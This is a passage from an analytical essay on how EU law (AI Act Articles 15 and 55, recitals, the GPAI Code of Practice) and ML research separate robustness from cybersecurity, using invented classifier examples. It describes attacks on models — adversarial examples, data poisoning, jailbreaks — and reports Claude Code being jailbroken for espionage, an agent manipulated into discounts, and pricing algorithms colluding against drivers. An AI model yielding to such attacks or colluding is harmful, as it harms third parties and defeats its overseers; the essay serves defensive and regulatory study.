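| All three tests pooled | none | 25% | about 18% |

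Retraining improves the pooled figure but doubles the errors in clear weather, where the car may do most of its driving. If each condition has its own limit, the original version fails under attack and the retrained version fails in both kinds of weather, so neither is ready for use. The makers can keep all three limits in one document without pooling the results.

The limits also have to be realistic, because an unjustifiably strict requirement can raise costs and even cause a project to fail. Avižienis and colleagues illustrate this with the original specification for the AAS, a planned replacement for American air traffic control systems. It allowed complete outages of no more than 3 seconds a year. A new contract in 1994 relaxed the limit to 5 minutes, but the project still failed, at a cost of $1.5 billion. Requiring robustness under any circumstances risks the same mistake.

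The concept also needs separate parts because a defence can work for one class of fault and not another. If a car has two identical cameras, each with its own copy of the classifier, the second can take over when the first breaks, because hardware usually fails independently. But tape that fools one copy may well fool the other, since both have the same flaw. Avižienis and colleagues say more generally that identical copies suit physical faults, whereas many design faults call for separately designed copies.

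Likelihood is harder to handle in a joint analysis. NIS2 defines risk as a combination of the loss or disruption an incident causes and its likelihood. Suppose a fleet of cars passes a million signs, 200,000 of them in rain and 100 with tape on them. At the original classifier's error rates, rain causes 20,000 misreadings and tape causes 60. If the makers budgeted by these counts alone, they would spend nearly all the money on rain. But they can get the rain figure from weather records, while the figure of 100 is a guess about what other people will choose to do. It could rise sharply if someone published instructions, and an attacker can pick the junction where a misreading does most harm. Both numbers can go into one analysis, but they need different evidence and different margins for error. Avižienis and colleagues admitted in 2004 that no consensus had emerged on how to measure dependability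 and security, and listed unified measures as a future goal.

NIS2 shows how one reporting regime can cover both attacks and accidents while still recording suspected intent. An organisation that suffers a significant incident must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. According to the directive's recitals, the organisation should indicate in the warning, where applicable, whether it suspects unlawful or malicious acts. It can therefore decide whether to report an outage before establishing who or what caused it.

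I think the reply answers the objection about testing, as long as the specification lists its classes of faults. It only partly answers the objection about responsibility. Bezombes and colleagues recommend a unified approach, but they also say that standards bodies must clarify who is doing what. Companies must do the same internally. If the classifier's 60% error rate under attack appears in a joint assessment that doesn't name anyone responsible for it, the machine-learning team and the security team can each assume that the other is working on it.

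## How the EU AI Act divides robustness from cybersecurity by intent

Article 15 of the AI Act covers accidents in one paragraph and attacks in another. The provider of a high-risk system is responsible for protecting against both, but the division affects how much protection the Act requires and what kinds of measures the provider has to take.

Software that reads X-rays can serve as an example, because medical devices are among the products that can make an AI system high-risk. Paragraph 4 of Article 15 applies if a hospital buys a new X-ray machine and the software misreads its images. Paragraph 5 applies if someone alters a few pixels of a scan so that the software reports a healthy lung as diseased, perhaps to support an insurance claim.

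### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 sets the general rule that a high-risk system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must perform "consistently in those respects" throughout its lifecycle. The Act doesn't define "consistently", but Nolte and colleagues suggest that it could mean low variance in accuracy or robustness over time. Suppose one system for reading X-rays is right 94%, 95% and 96% of the time in three successive months, and another is right 85%, 100% and 100%. Both average 95%, but the first has a standard deviation of about 0.8 points and the second about 7. Some variation is unavoidable, and nobody has said how much the law allows.

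The Act also doesn't define "lifecycle". Elsewhere it uses "lifetime", which might cover only the years a system is in operation, whereas a lifecycle could run from design to decommissioning. The Act exempts systems still in development from these requirements, unless their makers test them in real-world conditions. Nolte and colleagues think the word "lifecycle" may still mean that makers should consider the requirements during design.

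Paragraphs 2 and 3 concern measurement. The Commission must encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", and the provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The provider chooses the accuracy metric. This choice also affects robustness, which researchers usually measure as a drop in accuracy. The invented figures below are for 1,000 scans, 50 of which show disease:

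| | Old machine | New machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diseased scans that the software finds | 45 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Healthy scans that it clears | 905 of 950 | 910 of 950 |
| Overall accuracy | 95% | 94% |
| Share of disease found | 90% | 60% |

A provider that reports overall accuracy can say that the software loses one point on the new machine, even though it loses 30 points on the other metric. Nolte and colleagues want standards and Commission guidelines to specify how providers should choose a metric.

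Paragraph 4 covers robustness. It requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment, particularly those arising from its interaction with people or other systems. The provider must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this. Redundancy is optional and can include backup or fail-safe plans. For example, an AI system that reads X-rays might pass a scan to a radiologist whenever its confidence is low.

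The same paragraph has a rule on feedback loops for systems that keep learning after they go on the market. Suppose a credit-scoring model refuses most applicants from one district. It then receives almost no data on whether people there repay their loans, so its refusals distort the data used for its next update. The provider must eliminate the risk of such distortion or reduce it as far as possible. Nolte and colleagues note that a model that has stopped learning can also shift its own future inputs. Paragraph 4 doesn't mention such models, but their providers may still have to address the problem to meet the accuracy requirement in paragraph 1.

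Paragraph 5, the cybersecurity rule, requires a system to be resilient against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must include measures against a list of AI-specific problems, from data poisoning to "model flaws".

### Why noise and adversarial examples fall under different paragraphs

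Article 15 separates robustness from cybersecurity by intent, though it never uses that word. Paragraph 4, on robustness, covers problems that "may occur". Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, covers "attempts", attacks "trying to manipulate" training data, and inputs "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". Suppose software misreads a medical scan because of specks in the image. This is a robustness problem if the specks came from dust on the detector, but a cybersecurity problem if someone added them to fool the software, even though the model receives identical input in both cases.

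Nolte and colleagues use this distinction to map Article 15 onto machine-learning research. They link non-adversarial robustness to paragraph 4 and adversarial robustness to paragraph 5, and describe the mapping as a heuristic. Some duties belong mainly to other fields:

| Wording in Article 15 | Example | Closest field of research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors, faults or inconsistencies (paragraph 4) | A new X-ray machine produces images in a different style | Non-adversarial robustness |
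| Feedback loops (paragraph 4) | A lender's model learns from the results of its own refusals | Often fairness |
| Data poisoning (paragraph 5) | An intruder mislabels training scans | Adversarial robustness in its wider sense |
| Model poisoning (paragraph 5) | Someone tampers with a ready-made model that the provider builds on | Adversarial robustness in its wider sense |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion (paragraph 5) | Someone alters the pixels of a scan | Adversarial robustness |
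| Confidentiality attacks (paragraph 5) | An outsider works out whose scans were in the training data | Privacy |
| Model flaws (paragraph 5) | Unclear | None |

Jailbreaks aren't on the list in paragraph 5, but the list isn't exhaustive. Nolte and colleagues place jailbreaks closer to cybersecurity than to robustness.

The mapping is also incomplete because machine-learning researchers mostly test models, while Article 15 applies to whole systems, which can include sensors, databases and user interfaces. Nolte and colleagues conclude that a provider should assess each component separately and then combine the results. An X-ray reader with a very robust model could still fail if the program that resizes images for the model can't handle a new file format.

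Paragraph 5 also separates "AI specific vulnerabilities" from other system vulnerabilities without defining either. Nolte and colleagues propose a test in which a vulnerability is AI-specific if replacing the AI model with a non-AI model, such as a set of rules written by experts, would remove it. A stolen password for the hospital's server isn't AI-specific, because it would be just as useful to an intruder after the replacement. Data poisoning is AI-specific, because the poisoned training data would no longer matter. Evasion is less clear, because a spammer could still get past a spam filter by adding harmless words even if a person had chosen its word weights by hand. The test would suggest that this kind of evasion isn't AI-specific, even though paragraph 5 lists model evasion among the attacks on AI-specific vulnerabilities.

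The word "unauthorised" is harder to interpret. Software that screens job applicants can also be high-risk. Suppose an applicant hides keywords in white text in her CV so that the software will rank her higher. The employer has authorised her to submit a CV, but not to manipulate the ranking. Paragraph 5 doesn't cover what she did if "unauthorised" describes her access, but it does if the word describes the alteration. The second reading makes more sense because adversarial examples often arrive through a system's ordinary input, so the first would exclude many of the attacks that paragraph 5 lists.

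### What Recitals 75 and 76 add

Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law. They aren't strictly binding, but Nolte and colleagues note that the EU's Court of Justice has given them great weight. Recitals 75 and 76 explain the robustness and cybersecurity requirements, respectively.

Recital 75 calls for resilience to harmful or undesirable behaviour that results from "limitations within the systems or the environment", such as errors, faults, inconsistencies and unexpected situations (quoted in Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). The phrase "unexpected situations" doesn't appear in Article 15. It helps the argument that robustness covers distribution shift, because a new X-ray machine isn't obviously an error or a fault.

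Recital 76, as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 76 Cybersecurity appropriate to the risks*, concerns "malicious third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. It lists attacks on training data, trained models, the system's other digital assets and the underlying computing infrastructure. It covers attempts to compromise a system's "security properties" as well as attempts to alter its behaviour. Including security properties is useful because someone may extract patients' records from a model without changing its use, outputs or performance.

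The recital describes the attacker as "malicious", while Article 15 uses "unauthorised". A researcher who probes a hospital's software without permission is unauthorised but not malicious, whereas a technician who sabotages it may be malicious but fully authorised to use it. Since Article 15 is the binding text, "unauthorised" should carry more weight, but a court could use the recital to exclude people who mean no harm.

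The two recitals also overlap. An adversarial example exploits a limitation within the system, so Recital 75 alone could cover the altered scan. The stronger reason to put the scan under cybersecurity is that both Recital 76 and paragraph 5 name adversarial attacks.

### How resistance to attack moved from robustness to cybersecurity

Earlier EU policy documents placed resilience against attacks under robustness. According to Nolte and colleagues, the 2019 Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, published by an expert group the Commission appointed, included it in a principle called "technical robustness and safety" and didn't mention cybersecurity. The Commission's 2020 White Paper on Artificial Intelligence kept it under "robustness and accuracy". The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act was the first official document to distinguish accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and it moved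 resilience against attacks to cybersecurity.

Recital 27 of the final Act refers to the 2019 guidelines and keeps the older arrangement, placing resilience "against attempts to alter the use or performance of the AI system" under technical robustness. Article 15(5) puts almost the same phrase under cybersecurity. A lawyer could cite Recital 27 to argue that robustness in the Act includes resistance to attack, but the support is weak because a non-binding recital based on older guidelines can hardly outweigh the arrangement in the article itself. Nolte and colleagues think the recital's wording is a remnant of the drafting process.

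The 2021 proposal also required less than the final Act. Ludvigsen and colleagues quote its robustness rule, which required systems to be "resilient as regards errors, faults or inconsistencies". The final Act added the words "as possible" and a sentence about technical and organisational measures. For feedback loops, the proposal required "appropriate mitigation measures", and the final Act added a duty on providers to eliminate or reduce the risk as far as possible. The proposal already separated accidents from attacks, and the EU's lawmakers later strengthened the duty on accidents.

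### What depends on the split

The clearest difference in the final text is that a system must be "as resilient as possible" to faults but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues infer that the robustness standard is stricter. On their reading, the "appropriate level" in paragraph 1 is a general principle that paragraph 4 makes more specific, so an appropriate level of robustness means as much resilience as possible.

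Other articles make this less strict. The provider must take account of the system's intended purpose and the state of the art, may strike an appropriate balance between requirements, and may leave some risk in place if it is acceptable. Suppose a provider can retrain its X-ray reader on altered scans, with the same invented scores as the sign classifier. Retraining would raise the number of scans it gets right under attack from 400 to 700 out of 1,000, but lower the number on a new machine from 900 to 850. Taken literally, paragraph 4 counts against retraining, because the provider could have kept a version that handles new machines better. But a provider with good reason to expect attacks could probably defend the retrained version as an appropriate balance.

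The second difference concerns organisational measures, such as staff training, rules about who may edit data and plans for handling an incident. Paragraph 4 requires them for robustness, but paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, refers only to technical solutions. This is odd because, as Nolte and colleagues point out, EU data protection law and the NIS2 Directive both require organisational measures for security. They add that legal scholars criticised the omission while the Act was still in draft. A rule about who may add scans to the training data is an obvious defence against poisoning, yet Article 15 doesn't clearly require one.

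The gap is probably smaller than it looks. Recital 76 refers to "suitable measures, such as security controls", which aren't necessarily technical. Paragraph 5 also calls for measures to respond to attacks and resolve them, and a provider could hardly do this without assigning people to the job. The organisation that uses the system, such as the hospital, must also take technical and organisational measures so that its staff follow the provider's instructions.

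Paragraph 2, which deals with benchmarks, names accuracy and robustness but not cybersecurity. If resistance to adversarial examples isn't robustness in the legal sense, the paragraph covers a benchmark for it only as one of the "other relevant performance metrics". Nolte and colleagues assume that paragraph 2 does cover cybersecurity, which seems reasonable because the error rate under attack is a measure of performance. Whether such resistance is classed as robustness or cybersecurity matters more for general-purpose models, because the Act requires cybersecurity but not robustness for those with systemic risk.

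The list in paragraph 5 ends with "model flaws", which, unlike the items before them, are neither attacks nor inputs made for an attack. Nolte and colleagues suggest reading the term as flaws that let someone exploit an AI-specific vulnerability. They note that the listed attacks exploit the normal properties of a model that is working properly, whereas in software "flaw" often means a bug that a programmer introduced by mistake.

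The split depends on some such limit on what counts as a "model flaw". If every weakness in a model counted, the X-ray reader's trouble with a new machine would also fall under cybersecurity, and paragraph 5 would cover much of what paragraph 4 covers. The narrower reading avoids this, but one weakness can still fall under both paragraphs. For example, if training left the model too sensitive to small changes in brightness, either a new machine or an attacker could trigger an error.

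### Is the split artificial?

Nolte and colleagues write that the AI Act "artificially splits" the Cybersecurity Act's concept of cybersecurity, which covers accidents as well as attacks. But the AI Act lets a certificate under the Cybersecurity Act count towards Article 15, which suggests that the broader definition still applies.

If "cybersecurity" has its broad meaning in Article 15, the new X-ray machine falls under both robustness and cybersecurity, and the provider has to work out which standard governs. If it has a narrow meaning, the same word means different things in two EU laws that are supposed to work together.

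Nolte and colleagues also offer a justification for the split, or at least for its two standards. Errors and faults are mostly within the provider's control, so the law can reasonably expect more care. The provider has less control over attacks because it can't anticipate them all and attackers adapt to its defences.

The provider's degree of control explains the difference only roughly. A provider of software that reads X-rays has no say in when a hospital replaces its machine, but it has a lot of control over some attacks, because it decides where its training data comes from and who may change it. The fact that attackers adapt explains the difference better. A provider can test its software on every common make of X-ray machine, but a duty to be "as resilient as possible" has no obvious stopping point when the opponent adapts.

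This is a good reason to have two standards, but it doesn't show that accidents and attacks need separate concepts. The Act could have had one robustness duty with a different standard for each. The drafting history also doesn't suggest that the two standards were the original reason for the split, since the words "as possible" came later. Ludvigsen and colleagues did not object to the arrangement in the 2021 proposal. They found the rules clear and well aligned with good practice, and thought the rules together covered what engineers normally mean by resilience. They were more worried about enforcement.

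### Readers still use the words differently

Gardhouse and colleagues cite Nolte and colleagues on Article 15 but don't keep to the division by intent. They treat robustness as resistance to faults and changing conditions when they discuss how well AI agents perform, but in their discussion of misuse they say that robustness in Article 15 refers to a system's ability to keep working as intended when "users or third parties deliberately attempt to bypass or subvert its safeguards". They explain in a footnote that this part of their article concerns only adversarial robustness.

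They then quote paragraph 5, so they agree with Nolte and colleagues about which paragraph applies to attacks but differ on what to call the duty. The name could matter in court, because if resistance to attack counted as robustness, a claimant could argue that the provider had to make the system "as resilient as possible" to attacks and take organisational measures against them. The phrase "users or third parties" is also broader than the Act's "unauthorised third parties".

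Gardhouse and colleagues begin with an experiment that is hard to classify under Article 15. The AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending machine business in its office. Employees got it to offer steep discounts, and it failed to recognise that they were exploiting its prices. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. A vending machine agent is unlikely to be high-risk, but a similar agent could handle loan applications. The discounts could be described as errors that came from interaction with people, as in paragraph 4, or as the result of customers exploiting a vulnerability to alter the system's outputs, as in paragraph 5. The customers were supposed to talk to the agent, and asking for a discount isn't an attack in any ordinary sense.

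In another of their cases, pricing algorithms at German petrol stations learned to collude, which raised margins at drivers' expense, although no component had broken and no one had attacked the systems. Gardhouse and colleagues think the robustness requirement could extend to failures that arise when AI systems interact, but they criticise the Act for concentrating on technical faults and backups. They also think the list in paragraph 5 suits AI agents badly because it concentrates on tampering at particular points. An attacker might instead lead an agent through a long series of individually harmless steps.

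### Missing guidelines and later deadlines

Article 96 of the Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying Article 15, which could settle several of these questions. The Commission appears not to have issued them by early December 2026. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), published in May, cover only whether a system is high-risk and leave compliance with the requirements to later guidelines. In July, FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) still listed guidelines on the high-risk requirements, risk management and quality management as forthcoming.

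The Commission has moved faster on transparency, where the duties already apply. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) reports that on 12 November 2026 the Official Journal published 43 pages of guidelines on chatbots, deepfakes and labeling AI-generated content.

Article 15 doesn't apply yet. The amending regulation of July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates:

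- 2 December 2027 for systems with a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment or credit scoring
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are, or are safety components of, products under the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices

The Omnibus changed the Act's timetable but not its core requirements, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. The new dates are fixed. Legal 500 notes that they don't depend on the publication of standards, so providers may have to comply with Article 15 before they have detailed instructions.

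A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date generally comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. A provider that starts selling an X-ray reader in July 2028 could therefore avoid Article 15 as long as the design stays much the same. If the provider later retrains the model to cope with a new machine or resist a new attack, it will have to consider whether the retraining is a significant design change, which would bring the system under the Act.

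## The view that adversarial robustness is first a matter of model quality and safety

Many researchers study adversarial examples to find out how badly a model can fail, or how much its vision differs from people's, rather than to stop an attacker. They treat errors under attack as defects to fix by building a better model, although the AI Act names adversarial examples under cybersecurity. A related view treats chatbots' resistance to jailbreaks as a matter of safety, because the aim is to keep a model from helping its users do harm.

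### Three reasons to attack a model

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give three common reasons for testing how well a model withstands attack:

- **Defence.** Someone may attack the system if they gain from its mistakes, as a spammer does when a filter lets spam through.
- **Reliability.** The makers want to know the worst that could happen in a world with a lot of randomness in it.
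- **Comparison with people.** Researchers want to know how close a model has come to human abilities.

Defence is the only reason to study adversarial robustness that requires a real attacker. When the goal is reliability, simulated attacks are a way to find rare failures. Suppose a system fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting even one failure, so they can hardly distinguish this system from one that never fails. A deliberate search for failures has a much better chance of finding one. Carlini and colleagues argue that if a powerful adversary can't make a system misbehave, this is strong evidence that it won't misbehave by chance.

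However, the quality of this evidence depends on the search. If the adversary may change each pixel only by a small amount, we learn little about how the model handles fog, which changes many pixels by a lot. A weak search can also miss failures. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) treats the error rate under attack as a simpler stand-in for worst-case behaviour, and warns that a test with a fixed attack is relevant only if that attack would find adversarial examples whenever they exist.

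By 2019 models had nearly matched or overtaken humans on many tasks, yet small changes to the input could often reduce their accuracy to that of random guessing. Carlini and colleagues took this gap to suggest a fundamental difference in how humans and machines make decisions, although they noted that some adversarial examples also fool people who have very little time to look.

Later work found that part of the gap comes from the test. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a model that classified 73.71% of images correctly under a standard set of attacks on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. That was 3 points above the previous record. The researchers showed people the altered images that the model got wrong, and people got many of them wrong too. The attack had apparently changed those images too much for a fair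 test, so some of the remaining 26 points of error don't reflect a weakness in the model.

The reason for a test affects its design. A team protecting a spam filter can assume that the spammer has no direct access to the model, while a team testing the worst case for a car's vision system shouldn't. But Carlini and colleagues want a stated threat model in both cases, because without one nobody can disprove a claim of robustness. They also want adaptive attacks, so even researchers who care only about model quality have to think like attackers.

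### Attacks that need no subtlety

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked whether the usual experiment had much to do with security. In that experiment, the attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for real situations that would restrict an attacker in this way, and sorted attacks by what the attacker can get away with:

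| What the attacker may submit | Example |
| --- | --- |
| An input with a change that nobody could detect | None found |
| An input with visible changes but the same content | A pirate streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Anything that doesn't look suspicious | Someone on a banned list walks past a face-recognition camera and a guard |
| Anything that delivers a certain payload | Spam or malware |
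| Anything at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

People watching a pirated match will put up with odd cropping, so the pirate doesn't need to hide the changes to the video. In other cases a subtle change would help the attacker, but Gilmer and colleagues found no real product where it was essential.

They were particularly doubtful about adversarial examples involving stop signs. An attacker who wants a driverless car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Wind also blows signs over, so the car has to cope with missing signs anyway. Carlini and colleagues add in a footnote that real adversaries may have little financial motive to harm driverless cars.

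Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits an unaltered input and hopes that the model will get it wrong. Defences that raise the error rate on ordinary inputs make this attack more likely to succeed. Retraining the invented sign classifier on altered images doubled its errors in clear weather, so the attack would work twice as often in those conditions. Users of "Not Hotdog", a phone app that detects hot dogs in photos, have done something similar for fun, posting pictures that fooled it, including one of a dachshund in a hot dog costume.

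Ian Goodfellow, an author of both papers, disagreed with his co-authors about what such errors show. In a separate passage he argues that an attacker also cares whether an error is easy to find, works repeatedly and carries over to other models. A few dependable errors may be worth more to an attacker than many scattered ones. He would choose between models by estimating how often attackers will be present. For the invented classifier, the retrained version makes fewer errors overall only if more than one image in seven comes from an attacker:

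- Original: 5% errors on ordinary images, 60% under attack
- Retrained: 10% errors on ordinary images, 30% under attack
- Equal when 5(1 − q) + 60q = 10(1 − q) + 30q, where q is the share of images from attackers, so q = 1/7

Gilmer and colleagues suggested presenting defences against small changes to inputs as contributions to machine learning, not to security. They argued that errors an adversary finds "are still just errors" and worth removing if possible. This supports treating one kind of experiment as a matter of model quality, but not adversarial robustness as a whole. Gilmer and colleagues defined an adversarial example by the attacker's intention, and they criticised newer work for not being close enough to security. They exempted much older work on spam, malware and network intrusion because it dealt with realistic opponents.

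### What real attackers do

Many research attacks use gradients. A gradient shows how much the output changes as each input number changes, so an attacker can use it to decide whether to raise or lower each pixel's value. In the toy sign reader, the gradient of the total is the list of weights. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues heard people from industry say at a seminar that "real attackers guess". In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), they investigated whether anyone outside research uses gradients to attack.

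The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI-related harm, and found no incidents that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a cybersecurity company's working detector of phishing sites, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 pages. The researchers examined these by hand and found that the vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. A small subset of the rest used tricks known for decades.

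This gives the quality view some unexpected support. Criminals built those pages to deceive, but most of the pages confused the detector because they were unfamiliar, much as images from a new X-ray machine confuse a medical model. A detector that handled unfamiliar pages better would be harder to attack, even without adversarial training.

The evidence has gaps. The sample contained only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so it would have missed an attack that made the detector classify a phishing page as harmless with high confidence. An incident database also contains only what someone noticed and reported. Apruzzese and colleagues answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

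They also found that experiments on a single model can give a wrong estimate of how hard a real attack is. Facebook's spam detection had several layers, each combining machine learning with other methods. The first layers blocked attacks at scale, such as those that need many queries, and the system didn't respond instantly. A spammer had to get past every layer, so the error rate of one model under attack wouldn't show how much spam got through.

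Researchers usually measure how hard an attack is by counting queries, which leaves out the attacker's time. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their expertise in the subject. Apruzzese and colleagues looked at 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and classed 88 as papers on adversarial machine learning. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in dollars, and none measured the human effort.

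Other researchers have counted many more attacks. In *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), Tidjon and Khomh analysed 89 scenarios that they call real-world, drawn from the same incident database, the research literature and ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI run by the non-profit MITRE. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), Raff, Benaroch and Farris started mainly from ATLAS and ended up with eight. They object that in many supposedly real cases there was no malice, or the attacker had an easier way to reach the same goal.

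The counts of 89 and eight differ mostly because the two teams counted different things. Raff and colleagues left out cases with too little documentation and any attack that relied on human effort alone, such as the one in which Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages. These exclusions make sense for a study of automated attacks, but people write many jailbreaks by hand, so the remaining eight cases are weak evidence of how often jailbreaks happen.

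The evidence on classifiers has changed little since then. The case review by Raff and colleagues was already available as a preprint in 2023. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on systems that detect network intrusions, still cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that there is no concrete evidence of an intruder using gradients. It argues that outsiders usually can't see or query such a model, and that simple changes made blindly are the most practical attack.

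Attackers without gradients aren't necessarily harmless, though. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) answers the same objection by pointing out that an attacker could replace the gradient with random trial and error and otherwise follow much the same strategy.

The evidence of serious attackers is clearer for large language models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had jailbroken Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and used it in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, succeeding in a small number of cases. Searching an incident database for adversarial images would not have predicted this campaign.

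### When a hardened model is worth its cost

Raff and colleagues quantify the doubts about realism by calculating when a robust model is worth using. Let A be the accuracy of a normal model, p the share of its inputs that come from attackers, and z the accuracy lost by making it robust. They assume that every attack on the normal model succeeds and that attacks don't raise the robust model's error rate. If errors are equally harmful whether or not an attacker caused them, the robust model is worth using only if z is less than A × p. For a model that is 95% accurate and receives 1% of its inputs from attackers, the limit is 0.95 points, so the robust version must be more than 94.05% accurate.

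In the earlier invented example, a fleet of cars passed a million signs, 100 of which had tape on them. Retraining the classifier on altered images prevents about 30 misreadings of signs with tape, but it lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points in both clear weather and rain, which adds about 50,000 misreadings. Retraining would be worthwhile only if a misreading under attack did at least about 1,700 times as much harm as an ordinary one.

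Such a ratio is possible. Raff and colleagues give the example of a bank loan, where an honest borrower may return money paid by mistake but a fraudster will have moved it abroad. They say the two costs may differ by orders of magnitude. But training a robust model can also take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing.

They conclude that most companies should improve accuracy first and manage attacks by other means, such as checking a random sample of predictions, limiting who can query the model, and cryptographically signing training data so that later tampering can be detected. They recommend robust models mainly for companies whose data or model has already been stolen, and for products that customers can take apart, such as the antivirus program Cylance. A sign reader in a car that anyone can buy seems to fall into the second group.

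Raff and colleagues describe this as separating security from robustness. But access limits and signed data are security measures, so their argument still treats attacks on models as a security problem. It shows that a robust model is one of several defences, and often not the cheapest. The probabilities and costs behind the argument are also largely the three researchers' own judgement. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues make the compatible point in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study models in isolation, while in practice a model is part of a larger pipeline.

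### Jailbreaks under the AI Act and the Code of Practice

EU rules treat resistance to attack in general-purpose models, such as large language models, as a matter of both security and safety. The AI Act adds duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning that their most powerful capabilities could significantly affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

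Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues found no matching robustness duty for any general-purpose model. Suppose a language model summarises typed medical notes well but makes mistakes when a scanner has added stray characters. Article 55 doesn't require the provider to make the model resilient to such noise. But a company that builds the model into a high-risk system must make the whole system resilient to it under Article 15, even though the company didn't train the model.

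The Act doesn't explain the omission. Nolte and colleagues suspect it comes from the political negotiations, because general-purpose models weren't in the original proposal and later attracted a lot of media attention. They see no technical justification for it, since research suggests that these models also have trouble with noise and unfamiliar data.

They also ask whether "adequate" demands less than the "appropriate" level that Article 15 sets for high-risk systems. It might, since a model with many uses faces risks that are harder to predict. But the French, German, Spanish and Italian versions of the Act each use a single word for both terms, which suggests that the two levels are the same.

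Recital 115 explains that cybersecurity for these models includes protection against cyberattacks, model theft, unauthorised releases and "circumvention of safety measures", which covers jailbreaks. Nolte and colleagues conclude that cybersecurity in Article 55 includes adversarial robustness. The recital also lists "accidental model leakage", so the Act's division between accidents and attacks is less strict here than in Article 15.

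The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, arranges the same threats differently. Providers can follow this voluntary code to show that they meet their duties under the Act. Its chapter on safety and security has separate commitments for safety mitigations and security mitigations. The safety commitment requires mitigations that hold up well enough under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. The security commitment requires providers to protect the model itself against unauthorised access, unauthorised release and theft, and to state which kinds of attacker they intend to withstand, including insiders.

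| Problem | Recital 115 | Code of Practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A user jailbreaks the model | Cybersecurity | Safety mitigations |
| A thief copies the model's parameters | Cybersecurity | Security mitigations |
| An employee releases the model without permission | Cybersecurity | Security mitigations |
| The model makes mistakes on noisy text | Not listed | No separate commitment |

The Code's arrangement follows from who needs protection. A provider loses control of a model when someone steals it, but still has the model when a user jailbreaks it. The people at risk from a jailbreak are those the user might harm with the model's answers.

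Recital 115 and the Code don't necessarily conflict. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, and to reduce systemic risks. These duties are separate from the cybersecurity duty, so the Code can base jailbreak resistance on them instead. The recital describes what cybersecurity protection should take into account, but it doesn't prevent a provider from dealing with jailbreaks in its safety work.

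Placing jailbreak resistance under the safety commitment still has one practical effect. The Code exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than a model whose parameters anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it. If jailbreak resistance came under the security commitment, the exemption would cover that requirement too.

### Where NIST puts robustness

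NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide first published in 2023, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. It defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance in a variety of circumstances, and discusses it alongside accuracy under "valid and reliable". "Secure and resilient" is a separate characteristic. The headings alone seem to support the quality view.

The text under the headings supports this view less. The framework lists adversarial examples and data poisoning as common security concerns, separately from its discussion of accuracy and robustness. It also relates resilience to robustness, and it includes recovery from unexpected events that no attacker caused in resilience. A 2024 companion document on generative AI likewise places prompt injection and data poisoning under information security. The sign classifier's score of 900 in rain would therefore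 fall mainly under validity and reliability, and its score of 400 when attacked would fall mainly under security and resilience.

### A defect that someone can exploit

Supporters of the quality view are right that the defect exists before anyone attacks the model, but the same is true of ordinary software vulnerabilities. The flaw in the NGINX web server was a programming mistake whether or not anyone used it to take over a machine. A flaw only has to be exploitable to count as a vulnerability, so a weakness can be both a defect in the model and a security problem.

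The scarcity of real attackers justifies spending less on a problem, but it doesn't justify moving the problem to another category. The scarcity can also be temporary, since attackers may target the model once its owners have blocked simpler methods.

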